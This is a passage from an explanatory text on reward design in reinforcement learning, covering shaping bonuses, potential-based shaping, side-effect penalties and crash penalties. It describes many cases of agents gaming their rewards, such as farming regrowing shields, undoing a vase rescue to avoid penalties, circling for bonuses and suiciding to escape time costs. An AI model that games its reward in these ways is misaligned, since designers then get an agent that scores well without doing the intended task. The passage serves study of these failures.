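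The scoring wouldn't reveal an agent's morals, even if it had any, because rescuing the hostages earns the most points. An agent built to protect them and an agent built only to score would both rescue them if they played well enough. To distinguish the two, the designer would have to make rescuing reduce the total score. For example, if the scorpion were worth 2 points, rescuing everyone and winning would earn 5 points, while killing everyone would earn 6, so an agent that maximised its score would kill the hostages. If the designer wanted rescues, the score would be at fault. In the actual game, the score is right, but most of the agents fail to maximise it.

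### Rescuing the same unit again and again

Points for rescues can also reward a player for putting units back in danger. If a game gives 5 points each time the player brings a unit to safety and deducts 1 point for sending a unit back into danger, rescuing three units once each earns 15 points. But after rescuing a unit, the player can gain a net 4 points each time they send it back and rescue it again. Ten rescues of the same unit, with nine trips back in between, earn 41 points.

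Discounting doesn't prevent this. Sending the unit back loses 1 point now and gains 5 points k steps later, so it raises the discounted return as long as 5γᵏ is more than 1. With γ at 0.99, that holds for any rescue that takes up to 160 steps.

The designer could raise the penalty to 5 points, which would stop the agent from gaining points through the loop. But the penalty applies only when the agent sends the unit back. If units can wander off on their own, the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving a gate open and waiting for one to return to danger.

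A safer scheme pays for the number of units that are safe and not for the act of rescuing:

reward = 5 × (units safe now − units safe one step ago)

The agent now loses 5 points whenever a unit returns to danger, whatever the cause. Over an episode, the rewards add up to 5 times the change in the number of safe units, so sending a unit back into danger and rescuing it again earns nothing. With γ below 1, doing so loses points, because each loss comes before the matching gain.

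| Point scheme | One unit, rescued once | One unit, rescued ten times | Three units, rescued once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per rescue, −1 per return | 5 | 41 | 15 |
| 5 × change in the number safe | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 per safe unit, paid at the end | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The last two schemes give the same total reward without a discount, but rewarding each change gives the learner its reward at the moment of the rescue. Rewarding each change is a simple method related to potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses without changing which policy is best.

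If the reward depends on the number of safe units, a player who can build new units in a safe place can increase it without rescuing any. The reward also acts as a survival bonus, so the player loses 5 points for sending a unit out as a decoy, even when that is the best way to save the others. The designer still has to decide how much a safe unit is worth compared with a win.

The same kind of loop has appeared in trained agents. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, includes a scenario where the enemy team has a medivac, a unit that heals the others but can't heal itself. The trained team left the medivac alive until last and stopped attacking wounded enemies so that the medivac could heal them and the team could damage them again. Its return reached almost 25, although the maximum was supposed to be 20.

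Damage, like a rescue, is an event, while the enemy's remaining health is a state. If the reward were the fall in the enemy's total health, any healing of the enemy would reduce it, and a cycle of damage and healing would earn nothing. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding a player for collecting items along a path. If the items reappear, the agent can collect them forever without moving on, even though the reward seems a reasonable way to encourage progress.

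### The vase that an agent rescued and put back

In the rescue game, the agent undoes its own rescue so that it can earn the reward again. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found an agent that undid a rescue to avoid a penalty. They were looking for a general way to stop agents from causing damage that the reward doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their approach subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

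total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, and one natural choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it eventually contains a broken vase. A rescued vase therefore counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. The agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect its 50 points and put the vase back. The vase then broke, the world matched the baseline, and the penalties stopped. Krakovna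 and colleagues call this offsetting.

Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step on which the vase differs from the baseline. If the agent rescues the vase with 17 steps to go and leaves it safe, it loses 34 points. If it puts the vase back and the difference disappears after 5 steps, it loses only 10. The agent keeps the 50 points either way.

The penalty caused the failure, since an agent without one scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 meant a broken vase. Agents penalised using the do-nothing baseline scored 0 with two of the distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested. These were the best results for each measure from eight values of the penalty strength, β, between 0.1 and 300, so adjusting it didn't help.

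The reward made offsetting possible because the agent earned it for taking the vase off the belt, rather than for having an intact vase at the end. Suppose the agent received the 50 points at the end, and only if the vase was intact. With a penalty of 2 points per step, breaking the vase would avoid 24 points of penalties but lose the 50, so the agent would leave it alone. With a much larger penalty, the agent would let the vase break instead of rescuing it. Rewarding the final state would therefore remove the reason to rescue the vase and then break it, but it wouldn't guarantee a rescue.

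Krakovna and colleagues changed the baseline instead. Their stepwise baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest move only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would count as a new side effect. Because the vase takes a few steps to break, the method must also simulate what happens next in both cases. All the measures they tested with this baseline kept the vase safe.

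Another possible baseline is the state of the world at the start of the episode. It worked for the vase, which was whole at the start, but it caused an unwanted rescue in a second grid world. In that world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent's task was only to reach a goal square. With two of the three kinds of distance measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt because letting the person eat it would have changed the world from its starting state.

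The stepwise baseline can also fail when doing nothing is a poor point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill the coffee anyway, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

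## Bonuses for progress and when they are safe

The 5 points per rescue in the previous section were a shaping bonus, an extra reward that a designer adds for an intermediate step to speed up learning. The designer rewards the step because it is a means to the goal. But the agent's points for the step and the goal count toward the same total, so if the step is easier to repeat, the best policy may be to repeat it and never reach the goal. The argument against rewarding a chess program for captures is based on the same problem. A 1999 theorem shows that one form of bonus can't cause this problem.

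### Damage, new screens and army units

The StarCraft benchmark's reward for damage counted lost shield points as well as lost hit points. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regain their shields over time, so a team that left a unit alive could keep earning reward by damaging its shield until the battle ended. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams held back when they could have destroyed these units, let the shields recover, and then damaged them again.

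In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge for beating a gym leader. Whidden, who trained an agent on the game, added a bonus for exploration. The program kept a library of shrunken screenshots and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match in it. This got the agent out of its starting room quickly, but once outdoors it stayed in one part of the first town, where the animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that weren't in the library. Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but the bonus rewarded any change that made the screen look new enough. Raising the threshold for what counted as new removed the repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

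The bonuses can also be worth more than the goal from the start. μRTS is a small real-time strategy game for AI research, in which players harvest resources, produce units and try to destroy the enemy. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents on these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
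| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

Three combat units earn 12 points, more than the 10 that separate a win from a draw, and six earn 24, more than the 20 that separate a win from a loss. Discounting makes the imbalance worse. With γ at 0.99, a win 500 steps away is worth about 0.07 points now, less than the reward for a building. The researchers acknowledge that agents can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning algorithms perform worse.

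Agents that started from different random seeds reached similar returns on these rewards, but their win-loss records sometimes differed drastically. One method of controlling the units earned far more reward than another by harvesting more efficiently and producing more barracks and combat units, but its win record was about the same.

The best agent still won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 other bots, partly because of how the researchers selected it. They trained four agents with each method and kept the one with the best win-loss record, so they corrected for the proxy after training by selecting on the outcome they cared about.

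### Why OpenAI Five's bonuses worked

Huang and colleagues describe their reward as similar to that of OpenAI Five, a system that reached superhuman performance in the team game Dota 2. OpenAI Five's reward had the same theoretical flaw, since agents could also earn more from other things than from winning.

The opposition is the most likely reason that this did little harm. A team that gathers resources and never attacks will lose to a strong opponent, and its income ends with the game. OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. OpenAI also reported in 2018 that it subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's reward. Two teams that left each other alone to collect points would therefore gain nothing on average. The Protoss units in the StarCraft battles had no comparable way to punish a team for delaying.

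Agents can still find exploits after the bonuses are removed. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early StarCraft experiments without shaping, in which the rewards rose as hoped. The agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers had to change how the simulator handled its boundary.

### How small a bonus can do harm

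*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a game with only three states to show how little it takes to turn a means into an end. The agent can move or stay.

| State | True reward per step | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the middle state with probability ε, otherwise stays |
| Middle state (the means) | −1 | Reaches the goal state |
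| Goal state (the end) | M | Returns to the common state |

The agent can stay in the common state or the middle state for any number of steps, but it always leaves the goal state after one step. The game never ends, and the designer judges a policy by its average reward per step.

An agent that always moves spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two, so a full cycle averages 1/ε + 2 steps. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an average cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Always moving is the best policy, and the worst is to stay in the middle state forever, which earns −1 per step.

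Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to reach the middle state and replaces the −1 there with a reward of b. The agent does better by staying there than by cycling if

b > (M + b) / (1/ε + 2)

which rearranges to

b > Mε / (1 + ε)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.198, so a reward of 0.2 is enough to keep the agent in the middle state. Over 102 steps, staying there earns 20.4 points and a full cycle earns 20.2. When the agent stays, its true average reward per step falls from 0.19 to −1. Here b is the whole reward in the middle state. If the designer kept the −1 and added a bonus to it, the bonus would have to be about 1.2 to cross the threshold.

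The threshold depends on how often the agent can reach the goal. If ε is 0.001, a reward of just over 0.02 in the middle state outweighs 20 points at the goal.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a game this sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average.

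They prove the result only for the three-state game, though they expect it to apply more broadly. The StarCraft battles fit the pattern, since a team can win a battle only once but can damage a shield many times.

### Bonuses that nobody chose

A designer can create such a bonus without meaning to. Marklund and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ended the game. The learned reward gave points for being on the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

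This can happen because people tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, even if nothing in the clip earns a reward. A common reward-learning method assumes people judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single moves in this way, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

In the three-state game, with M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, about 18.6 for the middle state and about 19.8 for the goal. The middle state then looks almost as good as the goal, and the agent can stay there. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Even a small share of value produces the worst policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach the goal only rarely.

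### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that they had rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away from it. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of squares. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this long enough, it earns more than it would by going to the goal.

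As with the rescued units, the solution is to take the 3 points away when the agent moves back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

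bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens over any number of moves N:

return with bonuses = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

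The agent can't change the potential of its starting state. If the potential of the final state is zero, the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the game never ends and γ is below 1, the final term shrinks to zero.

Klassen gives the same result for single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With the bonuses, it becomes

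Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Because this holds for any policy, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the rewards with and without the bonuses are equivalent and therefore unhackable with respect to each other.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is a game in which it changes the best policy. It may not do so in a particular game, so a designer may still succeed with ordinary bonuses, as OpenAI did in Dota 2.

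### Value as a guide and value as a reward

In the three-state game, suppose the designer keeps the true rewards and gives the middle state a potential of b and the other two states zero. If we ignore the discount, the agent gains b when it enters the middle state, gains nothing extra while it stays, and loses b when it leaves. Staying in the middle state still averages −1 per step, however large b is.

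The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. With that potential, the expected reward is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action. An agent can then compare actions by their immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues showed that the same values produce the worst possible policy when the agent receives them directly as rewards.

Designers rarely know the true values, but they can use a rough estimate because even a bad one doesn't change which policy is best, though it may slow learning. Klassen describes a grid in which each move costs 1 point and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since the agent will lose about that many points on the way.

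### The shields and the boat race

The same rule would have removed the incentive to let shields regrow. Suppose the enemy has 80 points of health and 20 points of shields, and a win earns 200. Let the potential be the damage the enemy currently has, and set it to zero when the battle ends. The table compares the total rewards without a discount.

| What the team does | 1 point per point of damage | Potential-based bonus |
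|---|---|---|
| Destroys the enemy directly | 300 | 200 |
| Lets the shields regrow ten times, then destroys the enemy | 500 | 200 |
| Damages the shields 30 times and never wins | 600 | 0 |

With the potential-based bonus, the team loses the points it earned for damage when the shields regrow or the battle ends, so only a win changes its total.

The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a small version of the problem in CoastRunners, shows what such a bonus can't do. The boat should sail clockwise around a ring of squares. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. The boat can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps. Leike and colleagues note that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based.

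Making the arrow points potential-based isn't enough. If the potential depends only on the boat's square, a full lap returns the boat to the same potential, so without a discount the lap's bonuses add up to zero. The boat then gains nothing from racing or from going back and forth, so the designer has to put a reward for laps into the score itself.

Suppose the ring has eight squares and each completed lap earns 12 points. The designer can set the potential to 1.5 for each square of net progress since the last completed lap. If we ignore the discount and the penalty for each step, every move forward earns 1.5 points and every move back loses 1.5. On the final move of a lap, the boat earns 12 points and loses the 10.5 points of potential it had built up, for a net gain of 1.5. The bonus spreads the reward for a lap over its eight moves, and going back and forth earns nothing.

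### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, the potential of the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99, the agent receives 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second, so it chooses the wrong one. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

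Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the final move. This doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total and can mislead the agent in the same way. The correct rule is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that on its last move the agent gives back the potential it has built up.

The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The potential of a state in the middle of the map has to be zero when an episode ends there, but it can keep its usual value in episodes that continue past it.

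With several players, a mistake in the potential at the end of a game can create a new equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. Grześ uses a two-player game that ends with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. The players can always avoid the −10, so they would normally never end up there. But if that ending has a large enough potential, both players will go there and stick to that choice. Without a discount, any potential above 20 is enough.

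### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

A potential-based bonus preserves the best policy under the original score, even if the designer doesn't want that policy. If a designer added such a bonus to the score in CoastRunners, circling the lagoon would still earn more than finishing the race. In the corridor game with γ at 0.5, the side door would still be the best choice.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a limited learner will find the best policy. With γ at 0.9, the beginner in the corridor expects 0.75 points from setting out and 1 point from the side door. A potential that rises towards the main door gives the beginner points for each safe step, but the beginner loses them when it falls into a pit. Once it has estimated its returns accurately, it still expects 0.25 points more from the side door, and only getting better at the jumps can change that.

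The bonus can help before those estimates are accurate. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates already include the potentials. The bonus acts as an initial hint that experience gradually replaces. In the corridor, a good hint could keep the beginner practising long enough to learn the jumps.

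Even an ideal potential can fail if the learner's initial value estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. When the initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they were zero, it found one quickly, although its performance took longer to stabilise.

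With this potential, the best action in each state has a reward of zero and every other action has a negative reward. If the initial estimates are too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If they are too low, a poor action can turn out better than estimated, and the agent may keep repeating it. Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, but this may bias the agent too strongly toward or against ending the episode.

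The discount can also turn a bonus for progress into a small penalty. With γ at 0.99, moving from a state with a potential of 100 to one with a potential of 101 gives a bonus of 0.99 × 101 − 100, or −0.01. The total over the episode is still correct, but the immediate reward discourages a step in the right direction.

### A potential for land, armies and castles

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used potential-based bonuses in Generals.io, an online strategy game. Players expand their territory, build up an army and try to capture the opponent's base. The agent first learned to imitate strong human players, and then trained against earlier versions of itself with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The potential compared the two sides:

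Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's amount to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is zero when the two amounts are equal.

Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit per turn, so it takes at least 40 turns to replace them. Suppose both players have 200 units and one castle, and the scale treats a ratio of 10 to 1 as the maximum. If the agent uses 45 units to capture a second castle, the army term lowers the potential by about 0.03 and the castle term raises it by about 0.12. The agent therefore gets a bonus of about 0.09 immediately, long before the castle has replaced the 45 units.

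Without the bonuses, the agent quickly settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With them, it built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. The agent with bonuses won 71.9% (± 2.1 percentage points) of 2,000 games against the one trained by plain self-play.

The advantage was smaller when both versions played the same opponent. Against the agent trained only to imitate people, the version with bonuses won 73.6% of its games and the plain self-play version won 68.8%. The large head-to-head lead may therefore have arisen partly because careful play works well against an overly aggressive opponent.

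If Straka and Schmid set the potential to zero at the end of each game, the bonuses can't have changed which strategy was best, only which one the agent found in its training time. They don't mention this step in their description of the method. Without it, an agent would also gain from finishing with more land, units and castles, although in this game that would seldom conflict with winning.

### Bonuses that shrink once the agent succeeds

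Another approach is to reduce a bonus when the agent no longer needs it. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for μRTS to follow commands such as expanding the economy or producing heavy units. They point out that a bonus for following a command competes directly with winning. Their system therefore sets a target success rate of 80% for each command, and gives the reward for that command more weight in training when the agent falls short of the target and less when the agent exceeds it.

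A separate program chose the commands during play. The full system won 97% of games against one strong opponent it hadn't met in training and 34% against another, compared with 55% and 1% for an agent trained without commands. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the adjustable weights contributed.

Leenders and colleagues also checked whether the commands changed what the agent did. The agent produced 1.3 more workers on average when told to expand the economy, and all its new combat units were heavy when it was asked for heavy units. But commands to attack and to harass the enemy with workers did not measurably change where the army or the workers went, even though the agent met the success criteria for both 79% of the time. It probably met them largely by doing what it would have done anyway.

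## Penalties for traps, death and harm

A penalty acts as a price. An agent will pay it whenever the behaviour that risks it earns more than it loses, so a designer who deducts points for accidents also decides how many accidents are acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot earns r points per kilometre and loses D points per collision. If it drives L kilometres between collisions, each stretch earns

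r × L − D

If a robot earns r points per kilometre and loses D points per collision, driving scores higher than standing still when the robot averages more than D/r kilometres per collision. With 10 points per kilometre and a penalty of 50, the robot should accept collisions as long as they happen less than once every 5 kilometres. A designer can't tell whether 50 points is a severe penalty without knowing how much the agent earns between collisions.

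### The accident rate that a penalty implies

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 19 papers on reward functions for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it arrives safely. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows six of the nine. CARLA is a driving simulator.

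| Driving task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their final accident rate matches −2,342.)

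The original CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues read it, destroying the car loses 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving 0.02 millimetres. Leaving the lane during the crash loses another 2 points. The reward for the motion planner deducts 50 points for a crash, but it also deducts 50 for running out of time, and a parked car loses further points every second for not matching the desired speed.

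Knox and colleagues found shaping bonuses or penalties, such as points for overtaking, in all seven reward functions that preferred the crash. They counted none in the two that preferred parking, although one of these deducts 0.1 points for each step on which the car speeds up or brakes. For the two that preferred parking, they calculated the accident rate at which driving and parking are equally good:

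safe trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (arrival − parked)

At the intersection, this is 9.1 / 1.8, or about five crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a collision every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, a collision every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. By a rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash once every 2,000 kilometres.

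The time limit also affects these rates, because a parked car loses points until time runs out. The intersection task had a limit of 20 seconds in simpler scenarios and 60 seconds in those with a blocked view. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the longer limit lowers the return for parking from −1 to −3. A car that crashes once for every two crossings then scores better than a parked one, even though the collision penalty is 10 points in both cases.

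These figures don't show that the trained cars crashed on purpose. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, and under every reward in the table a safe arrival scores higher than a crash. The wrong ranking matters for a car that can't yet drive safely, because the score still favours setting off. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and one of the nine tasks was a racing game.

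The original CARLA reward gives 1,000 points per kilometre, so the collision penalty would have to rise to about 2 million points to cancel out the reward for 2,000 kilometres of driving. But with a penalty that large, a beginner that crashes every few metres might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

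They also suggest measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a ride is worth $20 to everyone concerned, one death per 580,000 rides would cancel out the value of those rides. People may find that rate too high or too low, but they can discuss it more easily than 0.00002 points. One price may not suit every road, however. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings, and argues that driving research still puts too little effort into designing rewards.

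### What an agent loses by dying

A crash or death that ends the episode also takes away everything the agent would have earned afterwards. If V is the return it could expect from carrying on, then

total cost of dying = D + V

In the corridor game, falling into a pit carries no penalty. But V is 5 one move from the main door, so an agent that falls there loses 5 points of future reward. A car halfway through a CARLA trip still has about 500 points to earn, so if it crashes it loses those as well as the 2 points in stated penalties, about 502 in total. A reward that ranks crashing above parking can therefore still train a careful driver.

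V can also be negative. Suppose a wolf loses 0.1 points per step, needs 200 steps to catch a sheep, and earns 10 points for the catch. Even if it always succeeds, hunting returns −10 points, so V = −10. If the wolf loses 1 point for dying, D = 1 and D + V = −9, so dying immediately scores 9 points more than hunting.

A wolf in a small game reportedly learned to run into a rock because this lost fewer points than an unsuccessful chase. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese news article, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, it had become worse at catching sheep. Hitting the rock presumably ended the game, since the wolf would otherwise have kept losing points for time.

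The account is second-hand, but the arithmetic supports it. If a hunt lasts T seconds and succeeds with probability q, it beats an immediate collision when

10q − 0.1T > −1

The wolf needs a success rate above 20% for a 30-second hunt and above 50% for a 60-second hunt. At 110 seconds or longer, no success rate is high enough. Whether the score was wrong therefore depends on how fast a skilled wolf could catch a sheep. If it could do so in 20 seconds, hunting was worth 8 points and the rock misled only beginners, like the side door in the corridor.

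The designer can remove the incentive to die early by making the death penalty at least as large as the total time penalty the agent could still avoid. In a 60-second game with a penalty of 0.1 points per second, that is 6 points. The intersection reward meets this condition, because a collision loses 10 points and waiting loses at most 3. The designer can also subtract the remaining time penalty when the agent dies, so that dying early saves nothing. If the agent instead gains points for each step, as with a survival bonus, it has a reason to prolong the game.

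Discounting reduces the weight of a death penalty the further away the death is. One of the driving papers used a γ of 0.9 with ten steps per second, so the penalty for a crash five seconds away had about 0.5% of its full weight. An agent trained that way has little reason to slow down early.

### Bombs that kill the player who lays them

A harsher penalty for death can backfire when the useful action is also dangerous. Pommerman, a research game based on Bomberman, puts four players in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, with wooden walls between them. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player lays it and kills anyone its flames reach, including that player. Bombs are the only way to clear wood or kill an opponent. Players get 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and no points before the game ends.

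Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the game *Pommerman* and warned that agents can get stuck by learning never to lay a bomb, because laying bombs is highly correlated with losing during training. Agents that lay no bombs avoid blowing themselves up, but they can't destroy their opponents.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how dangerous a bomb is to a beginner. After laying one, the player has nine steps to get away and five choices at each step, which makes about 1.95 million possible sequences. On a typical starting board, a player that moves at random dies from its own bomb between 38% and 46% of the time. On an empty board, which is the best case, it dies 16% of the time. In a long corridor, which is the worst case, only one of the sequences is safe.

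A player may need eight bombs to clear a path to an opponent. With a 40% chance of dying each time, it survives all eight less than 2% of the time, and even then it hasn't earned any reward. A beginner that hides until time runs out draws and scores 0, while placing one bomb carries a 40% chance of losing a point. The scoring correctly ranks skilled bombing highest, but everything the beginner has experienced favours hiding. Removing the penalty for losing wouldn't solve this, because the beginner would still almost never win.

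Wins can also be misleading, because opponents often blow themselves up and training then reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing. *Skynet* (2019) notes that in the team version, a player that kills itself still receives the reward if its teammate wins, which can reinforce the fatal behaviour. *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes an agent that stopped laying bombs and looked for a corner where it could wait for the others to eliminate themselves. The agent lost all five reported games, so this anecdote is not evidence that hiding works.

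To find out what was stopping agents from learning, Gao and colleagues trained them against opponents that never moved. They added bonuses, including 0.01 points for blasting a piece of wood and 0.5 for killing an opponent. After five days and 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, the agents still hadn't won. They then added a program that removed any move certain to lead to death, and the agents learned the task with the same rewards. Later, an agent won about 42% of its games against three copies of the game's built-in opponent. A player only as strong as those opponents would win about 25%.

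The agents therefore needed a way to practise with bombs without dying so often, and the points weren't the main obstacle. The program needs the rules of the game, though, and it is exact only if the whole board is visible and the bombs and opponents don't move.

In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), the protection came from imitation. The researchers trained agents on a smaller board with two players, using 24 parallel copies of the learner. In one copy, a simple search program chose the moves, and the network learned to imitate them as well as to win. It learned faster than an ordinary learner and ended up with a better policy. It also learned faster when the search program simulated 75 games per move than when it simulated 150. Kartal and colleagues think this was because the quicker program supplied more examples early on.

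Agents in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) learned to kick their opponents' bombs more actively than their own. Resnick and colleagues mention agents that laid bombs and kicked them at opponents like projectiles, a tactic that human beginners don't try.

### Nine good mints and a fatal tenth

In Pommerman, a bomb is dangerous from the start, whereas in WaferThinMints, the game with the generality trap, each of the first nine mints earns a point and the tenth kills the player.

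Anderson and colleagues tested their planning agents on two levels. On one, the agent had to collect nine points and then wait for time to run out. On the other, the agent could win by leaving through an exit, but a run counted as rational only if the agent had nine points before leaving.

| Level | Rational runs out of 360 | Agents with at least one | Agents rational every time |
|---|---|---|---|
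| No exit | 235 | 26 of 36 | 21 |
| With exit | 48 | 8 of 36 | 4 |

A repeat with 25 agents gave similar results, with 337 of 500 runs rational on the first level and 83 on the second. Most planners could stop at nine mints because they could simulate the tenth and see that it would kill them. The exit caused most of the failures. Anderson and colleagues describe it as an added greed trap because many agents left as soon as they could win. But their own competition ranks wins above points, which makes leaving early sensible, so the second level is weak evidence about how agents handle harm.

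The learning agent A2C had no simulator, and it did much worse. In Bontrager and colleagues' version, losing also deducted 20 points, and a waiter put new mints on the board at random. The waiter could trap the player or force it to eat a mint by putting one on its square. The best strategy was to eat little at first and collect the rest of the nine mints near the end.

A2C averaged −6.21, the lowest of the seven agents in the study, while the best planner averaged 8.75. If every game reached nine mints, a survivor scored 9 and an agent that ate the tenth scored −11. A2C would then have died in about three games out of four.

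The A2C agent's behaviour suggests it had learned part of the rule. It rushed to the room with the first mints, ate them and mostly stayed there, avoiding further mints until the waiter trapped it. A green bar on the player showed how full it was, but Bontrager and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent used the bar or judged the danger from the number of mints on the board. It never learned to save its eating for the end. Unlike on the other games, its training hadn't finished after five million frames, so the score may understate what A2C could learn.

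A larger penalty wouldn't necessarily help, because it wouldn't make the fatal mint easier to recognise. An agent that can't tell the tenth mint from the ninth could respond by avoiding all of them.

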